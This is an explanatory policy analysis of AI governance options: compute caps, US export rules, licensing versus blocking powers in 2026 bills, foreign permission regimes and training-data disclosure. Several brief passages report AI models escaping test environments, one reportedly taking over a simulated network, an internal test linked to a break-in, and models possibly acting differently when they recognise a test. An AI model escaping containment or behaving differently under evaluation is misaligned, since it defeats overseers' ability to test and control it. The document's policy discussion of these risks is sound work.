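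Suppose a cap on the size of training runs lasts three years, and every year companies double their chips and make their methods three times as efficient. Models keep improving under the cap because developers can use the new methods. When the cap ends, the largest possible run immediately becomes eight times bigger. If the law had instead banned new training runs but let research continue, the first new model would benefit from eight times as much compute and methods 27 times as efficient, equivalent to a 216-fold increase in compute.

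Lifland calls the unused improvements in method a "software overhang", and he worries that a rival could steal them in the meantime. This is his main reason for wanting to slow research as well as training. A share cap slows both, but it leaves a stockpile of chips. Those chips would be serving customers, and a company could move them back to research as soon as the cap ended. Of the three designs, only a capacity cap stops chips from piling up, but it also limits ordinary use the most.

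How much this matters depends on how long the cap lasts. The number of chips in the example only doubles in one year, but it would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year treaty unless the treaty also limited chip production. Governments could lift a cap gradually, but not if it ended because a treaty had collapsed. To stop anyone from exploiting the stockpile, the AI Futures Project has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal.

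### Foreign rivals

According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, David Sacks thinks the American lead over China is so short that "every month counts". If he is right, even a one-year delay might let China take the lead.

But the United States has far more computing power than China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage at nine to one, while ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of 16 to one for the leading companies. If American companies cut the capability share from 66% to 15%, their compute for research would fall by a factor of 4.4, but they would still have between two and four times as much as Chinese companies that kept spending 66%. That margin could disappear if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, an objection Parrack considers.

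Chinese companies also train on the output of American models and buy data sets more cheaply once American companies have finished with them. A slower American industry would give them less to copy, so their progress would probably slow too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, so it thinks an American slowdown that China didn't join could gain a year or so at most.

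The worry about China is a good argument against a long cap that applies only in America, but a weaker one against a short cap. The argument also needs to specify how large a lead would be enough, because otherwise "get ahead first" can justify waiting forever. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could safely slow down, and none had a clear answer.

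### A limit already in law

The United States already limits Chinese companies' access to compute. The Commerce Department issued a rule on November 16, 2026 that covers data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk. At the useful speed assumed above, 760 H100s could perform about 9.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the European threshold.

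Existing providers have 90 days to get licences. Officials will decide each case separately and have not said what factors they will consider. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American buyers are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. It also estimates, using a model, that each 10% of this rented compute that the rule blocks would set China's frontier compute back by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would set it back by five or six months. The rule could therefore give American companies more room to slow down, if their government wanted them to.

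The rule has large gaps. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos. Smuggling is also a problem. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. If they have trouble following purchases on that scale, a treaty tracking every group of 16 chips would be very hard to enforce. A cap on a few American companies would be easier to enforce, since officials know where those companies are.

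### Amodei's objection

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow AI development without a compute cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe that they couldn't. A cap would restrict Anthropic's own research, so he has a direct interest in slowing AI some other way.

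According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he would let regulators block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This follows from his belief that safe development is possible. If two companies train equally large models and only one has good safeguards, a compute cap stops both, while a capability threshold can let the careful one continue. *Training Compute Thresholds* partly supports him, since it treats compute only as a first filter.

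The main reply is that nobody can measure danger well enough. According to Common Dreams (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what a model might do later. They fear that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, objects that nothing in the proposal would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

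Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei, who cites China as a reason to oppose a pause, would support one that China joined. If not, his opposition must rest on his other two reasons, and Mowshowitz can't find an explanation of why Amodei thinks powerful AI can be made safe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI likes much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it, since the only federal bill the company has promoted was much weaker.

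The AI Futures Project agrees with part of Amodei's case. It says in its August paper that a well-run system based on assessing each company's risk would be better than a fixed share of compute, because it would reward companies for safer methods. But such a system relies on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for favourable findings, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute applies to everyone equally, and violations are easier to prove.

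The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. British testers recognised Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, which suggests that capability thresholds can work for dangers that people know how to test for. But OpenAI missed several warnings that its own models were escaping from their test environments. Capability thresholds are therefore a reasonable basis for rules on hacking, but a much weaker one for rules on loss of control, because a model might behave differently when it recognises a test.

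Lawmakers could also combine compute caps with delays. Amodei's plan includes a waiting period before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026; the forum names of Lifland and Dean) concludes that share caps are about as good as such delays, or slightly better. It favours using both if that is politically feasible, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting effects.

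### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than any share cap. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, Common Dreams reports. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Sanders compared the industry to a driver approaching a cliff, and said such a driver should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

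The bill's ban depends on what an AI system can do, so enforcing it raises the same measurement problem as Amodei's thresholds. Regulators would have to recognise a superintelligent system before anyone finished building it. A run cap could give them a practical limit well short of that point, but it would also stop some harmless models. How the pause would end is clearer than for the other plans, because Congress could end it by passing regulations. But if Congress couldn't agree on them, the pause would continue indefinitely, whatever researchers had learned about the danger.

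AI safety rules are popular with the public but would be hard to pass in Congress. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and that four in five want safety rules even if they slow development, though that is not the same as wanting a ban. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump opposes any binding rules on AI, and if he vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, the bill would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House, where 80,000 Hours counts at least 250 Democratic seats.

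## Licensing and the power to block a model

The Sanders–Casar bill would pause all advanced AI development. Most other federal proposals would have officials judge models one at a time and keep the dangerous ones off the market. Their supporters often compare AI with drugs and aircraft, which need licences. But nearly all the federal bills of 2026 would create only a power to block models, so a developer could release one without approval unless the government blocked it.

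### The parts of a licensing regime

A law that forbids people to release a model without permission also has to define which activity needs a licence and what standard applicants must meet. Licensing requires a test for that standard and an authority with enough competent staff to run the test or check the results. A deadline stops the authority from refusing applicants by never answering them, and an appeal lets them challenge a bad decision.

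American drug approval has all six parts. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and that it works, usually with clinical trials on progressively larger groups of patients. The FDA aims to decide most applications within 10 months of accepting them for review, and urgent ones within six. If the FDA rejects an application, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal appeals court.

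The manufacturer of a new airliner must get the design certified by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Much of the standard is numerical. A failure that would destroy the plane can be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and everyone in a full cabin must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

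| Part | Drugs | Airliners | Frontier AI in the US, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Selling a new drug | Building to a new design | Workable: training or releasing a model above a compute threshold |
| Standard | Safe and effective | Numerical limits on failure | None agreed |
| Test | Clinical trials | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Good for hacking, weaker for biology, poor for loss of control |
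| Authority | FDA | FAA | A small centre in the Commerce Department |
| Deadline | 10 months, or six | Five years for the applicant, after which newer rules may apply | Up to 30 days, in a voluntary scheme |
| Appeal | Hearing, then court | Court | No dedicated procedure |

The standard is the biggest gap, though the FRONTIER Act attempts one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to how the FDA judges drugs, but it is a weak standard for a very useful product. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. At $13 million a life, roughly the figure American transport officials use, the expected loss is $1.3 billion a year, so the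 model passes easily. Aviation regulators would not certify an airliner with a 1% yearly chance of killing its passengers, however many people wanted to fly in it.

### From 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made licensing a mainstream idea in May 2023. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of a company's control. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

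That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for an independent licensing body. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or of models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition, would have needed a licence. To get one, they would have had to run programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions were mostly about how a company works, and the framework didn't specify how a model had to perform in its tests.

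Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, published the most detailed early case for frontier regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that ordinary product rules might fail because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly once someone publishes or steals them. They wanted governments to start by developing safety standards and requiring developers to register and report. They saw licensing as a possible later step, which might be too burdensome for the models of 2023 but would become reasonable if the risk to public safety grew severe enough. On timing, the paper was closer to the "too early" camp, although people often cite it as a call for licences.

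In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, lead author on the 2024 statement on evidence, doubted that a licensing agency could work. They argued that researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a model was trustworthy, and no clear path to one. They also asked who in government would have the expertise, and how it would stop the list of licensed products from growing. A regulator that promised safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy would find that some of these goals conflict. Licences could also protect the companies that already had them.

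By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this position, as in the earlier one, because a licensing law would now have applied to its next release. The politics had also changed. A bill in the 118th US Congress to create an AI Safety Review Office had lapsed in January, and Trump had revoked Biden's reporting rule.

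Blumenthal and Hawley changed their approach too. Their September 2025 bill would require government testing before release but sets no pass mark. The Department of Energy would run the tests, and officials would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress. This answers part of Guha and colleagues' objection, because the government would gather test results before writing the standard.

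### Eighteen days in June

The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 made the Trump administration much more interested in controlling model releases. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior officials considered compulsory licences modelled on drug approval. The executive order Trump signed on June 2 was milder. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that companies may choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and that the order explicitly rules out any licensing scheme. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, who had lobbied against that draft, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release.

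Ten days later the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, an Anthropic model in the same class as Mythos. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

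Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. He takes no position on whether the danger justified it, but he objects that officials were caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process. Of the items in the table above, the government had little more than an authority and an activity.

The Trump administration, which was publicly hostile to AI regulation, stopped a model within ten days of announcing that its own scheme was voluntary. This weakens the common argument that companies will be free to release what they like if there is no blocking law. A company that fears arbitrary interference might prefer a statute with a deadline and an appeal.

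### The proposals of 2026

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | A court, if a federal or state attorney general asked | Breaking the Act's transparency rules | Ordinary court procedure |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage | 45 days, then 90 days at a time; hearing and court review |
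| Senate draft (September) | The government, with its powers still under discussion | Certain models judged unsafe | Company could go to federal court |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Judge must agree first |

The Great American AI Act has no emergency power, and the licences it creates go to auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license private organisations to check whether large developers were managing catastrophic risks adequately. Trahan's reason for using private auditors, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier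 Model Releases*, is that the government "cannot verify every AI model itself, nor should it try". Bullock points out that a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to do anything if the auditor found its precautions inadequate.

The FRONTIER Act closes that gap in an emergency. A licensed assessor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within three days. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order covering training and internal use as well as release, without notice if the danger is too imminent to allow it. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court. A company that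 defies an order could be fined $10 million a day. A single provisional order would have been long enough to cover the 18-day suspension of Fable 5.

One clause in the filed text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires large developers to register. It resembles a licence because they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials don't decide whether the model is safe. Companies that ignore the requirement face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

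Trahan's November revision would leave stronger state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models, Lau and colleagues report. By November 29, she had published a section-by-section summary but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Senate draft is harder to assess. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating it in September, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays what aides and others close to the talks told Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.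 Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill, but he will lose that post when Democrats take over the Senate in January. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which has no clauses yet to compare with the others.

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers as the FRONTIER Act but requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas the Act lets the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterward. Under Anthropic's draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, as Baker Botts explains. No other agency could suspend a model, which would prevent another department from repeating what happened to Anthropic in June. A similar provision in the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency order the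 only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

CNA quotes Charlie Bullock calling Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading labs have done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He seems right on both counts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would turn the state transparency laws into federal law, override the states and strengthen CAISI.

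None of these texts states how likely a catastrophe must be. A "foreseeable, near-term risk" of 50 deaths could mean a 60% or a 2% chance. Officials and judges would have to settle the threshold in the first case, probably within a few days and while the company's lawyers argued for the higher figure.

### Aircraft without certificates

The comparison with aircraft comes from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. He proposes compulsory outside tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or authorised private organisations could run the tests, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

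The FAA comparison fits the testing better than the power to block a model. An aircraft maker has to prove that a design is safe before anyone flies in it, and the FAA doesn't have to convince a judge that the next flight will probably kill 50 people. Under Anthropic's draft, a model that did badly in its tests could still go on sale if the government couldn't show that a disaster was near. The reported grounds for blocking a model also leave out automated research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list. This is odd, given his later alarm about AI speeding up its own development.

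Aviation also shows the risk of relying on private evaluators. The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The AI bills would use outside organisations instead, but the developers would still pay them. Bullock expects such auditors to compete by causing their customers the least trouble, unless a regulator can revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to tie an auditor's payment to the results of its audit, but an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient.

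### Why the choice affects timing

Suppose developers finish 20 frontier models in a year, and tests clear 14, show that one is dangerous, and leave five uncertain. A licensing authority that requires proof of safety would keep six models off the market, while an authority that can only block models shown to be dangerous would stop one. If one of the five uncertain models is in fact dangerous, the licensing authority would keep it off the market along with four harmless ones, and the authority with only a blocking power would allow all five.

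Better tests would leave fewer models whose safety is uncertain, so the two systems would produce nearly the same results. While tests are poor, licensing is expensive because it holds back models that can't be shown to be safe, and a blocking power misses many dangerous models. If nobody can measure safety, that is a good reason to say it is too early for licences, but it doesn't rule out a blocking power, which needs convincing evidence about only one model. If no model is dangerous yet, officials have no reason to use the power, and companies pay little beyond the cost of testing. Opponents of a blocking power therefore have to argue that officials would abuse it or that the testing costs too much.

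American drug law has used both systems. In 1937 a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Congress passed a law the next year that let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA blocked it. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide. She repeatedly found the data incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors in Europe and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects. Congress then changed the law, and since 1962 companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

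AI policy could follow the same path, starting with a power to block models and moving to licences once tests are good enough. However, both drug laws followed disasters, and the second also depended on a stubborn reviewer who made the weaker system work.

The systems proposed in the 2026 bills would also take time to set up. The FRONTIER Act gives the government 180 days to write rules for licensing assessors, and the largest developers must then hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If the bill became law in July 2027 and the first licence came three months after the rules, a developer could wait until about the end of March 2029 to hire one. The emergency power doesn't seem to depend on those rules, but until a developer hired an assessor, the Secretary would have to learn of a danger from someone else.

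Employees are an obvious source of information about dangers. The Great American AI Act would have protected some whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act dropped those protections, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. An employee who confidentially reports a danger to the government could therefore still lose her job.

### India's permission rule

On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling internet platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. It asked them to report on their compliance within 15 days. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the deputy minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the requirement applied to large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission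 requirement but still required platforms to label unreliable models.

The advisory specified what needed permission and who could grant it, but it set no standard, test or deadline and provided no appeal. Every language model makes mistakes, so a company couldn't tell whether its model was unreliable enough to need permission, or what would persuade officials to grant it. The advisory's legal force was also doubtful.

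This is good evidence that simply demanding permission doesn't work, but weak evidence about licences in general. The ministry was worried about false or biased answers in the months before an election, and it gave companies no time to prepare. A licence with a published test, for a few models that can break into networks, would be a different proposal.

### China's filing system

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The formal term is "filing", but in practice it works like a licence, because a company can't normally launch a covered service until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

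The first approvals came within weeks, before China had a detailed national standard. A technical committee published one in early 2024. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and sets pass marks. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

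By the end of 2024 the administration had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. Chinese companies kept improving their models in the meantime, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. So a government can run a large permission system for AI without halting its industry.

But we can learn little about catastrophic risk from China's experience. Officials can check 1,000 answers for political content much faster than experts can find out whether a model will take over a network. The rules also exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't have covered an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The authority did get a standard soon after it needed one, and it reflected what officials cared about and could easily check.

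### Can a licence come before a standard?

Guha and colleagues object that a licence has no content until people agree on what a safe model is. Supporters of licensing reply that licensing should come first, because nobody settles on a standard until an authority has to apply one.

There is some historical support for requiring licenses before detailed standards exist. Congress passed the first federal law on aircraft safety in May 1926, and the Commerce Department certified its first aircraft design ten months later, under rules far simpler than today's. In 1962, Congress required well-controlled studies to prove that drugs worked, but it did not define those studies in detail. The FDA published its detailed definition in 1970.

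However, some of the work of setting standards can be done without the power to block a model. The UK's AI Security Institute built its hacking tests without that power, but it hasn't had to choose a pass mark. When Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, the institute could publish the success rate and leave others to decide whether it was too high. A licensing authority would have had to make that decision itself and defend it to a company that disagreed.

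So officials could probably set a standard for hacking risks within a year or two of being told to. A standard for loss of control would be much harder to set. The officials of 1927 knew what a crash was and had plenty of wrecks to examine, but researchers have no test that shows how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring, and a law can't create one. If a licence required proof of this, officials would have to either ban every frontier model or accept evidence that proves very little.

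Someone would also have to write the standard. CAISI has a budget of $15 million a year, which the Great American AI Act would raise to $100 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft would also let the centre pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for creating that post in one line of its definitions. Bullock argues that if AI may need serious regulation within ten years, and perhaps within two, the government should start building expertise now, because doing so takes more than a few months. The same staff would be useful for testing models, blocking them and working out whether licences are a good idea.

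### Queues

Sacks has dismissed pre-release approval as a "DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long waits. The worry about delays is reasonable. An agency that receives three applications a month and can finish two will have 12 waiting after a year, which is six months' work. A delay also does more harm in AI than in most industries. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the best unreleased models will be able to handle tasks nearly 70% longer by the end of a 90-day review. Companies that want to use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in their software also have to wait, while attackers may have access to something similar.

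The length of the queue depends on how many models need approval and how many people review them. Sacks himself said that Trump's order should apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to every new version. A licence with that scope might cover a handful of models a year, although someone would have to test every new model at least briefly to identify them. More money for reviewers also helps. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and its decisions became much faster.

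A licensing law can also make approval automatic if the agency misses its deadline. That protects companies from slow officials, but an understaffed agency would then approve models it hadn't examined.

The objection has little force against the 2026 bills, because under a blocking power developers don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model. A shortage of assessors could still cause problems, since the largest developers would all need an assessor at about the same time.

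### Who controls the decision

Critics of licensing have long suspected that large companies want it to keep out small ones. The bills try to avoid this by covering only the biggest developers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says smaller companies should be free to build technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. This limit answers the worry about start-ups fairly well for now, but the few companies covered can still influence the standard, and they employ many of the people who understand the tests.

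Political abuse is a more immediate danger. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Trump administration before June 2026, and CNA reports that the government banned the company from the Pentagon in February. Whatever the real reason for suspending Fable 5, a president who could refuse licences would have a powerful way to punish any AI company that annoyed him. He could use a power to block models in the same way, but he would have to act publicly against a particular model and explain why, whereas an agency can delay a licence application without giving a reason.

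This is the best reason for Anthropic's insistence on a judge. But requiring a judge slows the government down and may also compromise secrecy, because evidence that a model can help make a weapon may be dangerous to reveal in court. The FRONTIER Act's compromise, a short order first and a hearing afterwards, seems better suited to an emergency. It limits how long an unjustified order can last without making officials win a lawsuit while a dangerous model is running.

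### Harm that money can't repair

Many critics of licensing would rather let companies release any model they like and pay for the damage it causes. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability works badly when the damage could exceed what a company owns. A company worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. Payment also can't bring back the dead. Shavell argued that such risks strengthen the case for safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt.

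That is an argument for acting before the harm, which both a licence and a blocking power allow. But a blocking power works only if the authority hears about the model in time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may release a new model and publish its report on it at the same time. Assessors inside the largest companies would probably know earlier. A smaller lab would have no assessor, so if it published an open-weight model, the Commerce Department might not learn of the danger until it was too late to recall the copies.

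Congress could fix this without creating a full licence. It could require developers to give notice, say, 30 days before releasing a model above the compute threshold, and let them go ahead if the government didn't object. Trump's order already uses that period for companies that volunteer. Officials would have time to run the tests that exist, and could let a model through without an agreed definition of safety. But every covered release could be delayed by up to a month, and the authority would need a way to extend the period when a test gave a worrying result. Kelsey had 60 days to judge thalidomide, which was enough only because she could restart the period.

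## Disclosure of training data

Officials who received a notice 30 days before release would know that a new model was coming, but not what data it was trained on. Developers used to publish that information. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five data sets and the share of training text that came from each. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no such list, citing competition and safety.

Most large developers now disclose similarly little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 for publishing information about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 index used some different criteria and included new companies, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

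### Four degrees of disclosure

A narrative summary describes the data in general terms, such as "public web pages and licensed news articles". A list of main sources names the biggest data sets and websites. An itemised list identifies every book, article or picture. Under confidential access, an authority can inspect the data or the company's records, but the public cannot.

| Degree | Copyright holder | Privacy regulator | Safety researcher |
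|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | Learns that a model used novels, but not whose | Learns whether a company trained on its users' conversations | Can compare companies' general practices |
| List of main sources | Can look for a large website or a known pirate library | Can pick out sites full of personal details and investigate | Can study any named data set that is public |
| Itemised list | Can find a particular work, then sue or ask for payment | Can trace a page about a particular person | Can check whether test questions were in the training data |
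| Confidential access | Learns nothing directly | Can search the data for sensitive records | Can search for dangerous material, if the authority employs her |

More detailed disclosure isn't always better, because an itemised list of web pages about private individuals would itself spread personal information. European privacy regulators can already demand a company's records under data-protection law, so a public summary mostly helps them decide what to investigate.

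### The rules in Europe and California

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train any general-purpose model they offer in the EU. The requirement also covers open-source models and models well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Companies must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

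California's AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post documentation of the training data for any generative AI system released since 2022 that Californians can use. The law has no compute or revenue test, so it covers a two-person start-up as well as OpenAI. Its few exemptions include systems built for national defence.

| Subject | EU form | California's AB 2013 |
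|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Public data sets | Names of the large ones, with links | Sources or owners of the data sets |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10% of domains | No separate item |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
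| Copyright | Steps taken to respect opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works |
| Personal data | Whether the company used its customers' data, and from which services | Whether the data includes personal information |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it | Whether the developer used any |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None in the statute itself |

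The European ranges are very wide. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could tick the same box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other.

A company has to name a public data set only if it makes up more than 3% of the combined size of all the public data sets of that type that the company used. This rule can leave out large data sets such as Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. If a book averages 100,000 tokens, Books3 contains about 20 billion tokens. A company that used 10 trillion tokens from public data sets would have to name only those with more than 300 billion tokens, so it could cover Books3 with a general description of its smaller data sets.

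The rule on websites also favours large owners. If a company scrapes 30 million domains, it has to list the 3 million that supplied the most content. An illustrator's 40-page portfolio would probably be too small to be listed. Smaller companies only have to list the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is fewer. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that companies answer questions about unlisted sites.

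The Commission left the exact mix of sources off its disclosure form to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but won't check whether the company used a particular work.

California's list is vaguer. According to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*, the bill's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted to help consumers decide whether to trust an AI system. The list is less useful to artists. An illustrator who suspects that xAI trained its Grok model on her drawings may get a data source and a collection period to investigate, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

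### What companies have published

The European rule produced few summaries at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for summaries in January 2026, five months after the duty began. They found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI and Google had included brief descriptions in the documents accompanying their models, but these were far less detailed than the form requires, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

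Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on 242 points. The best document came from the Swiss team behind Apertus, an open model. It followed the form closely, filled in every field and marked those that didn't apply. It scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft left out the section on the sources and uses of personal data. It responded to a question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which doesn't answer the question.

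Bria AI, an image-generation company, scored 87% and 95% while revealing little about its sources. It said it used only licensed data, and the form requires hardly any detail about such data. A high score therefore mainly means that a company filled in the form well, and outsiders may still not know what its model was trained on.

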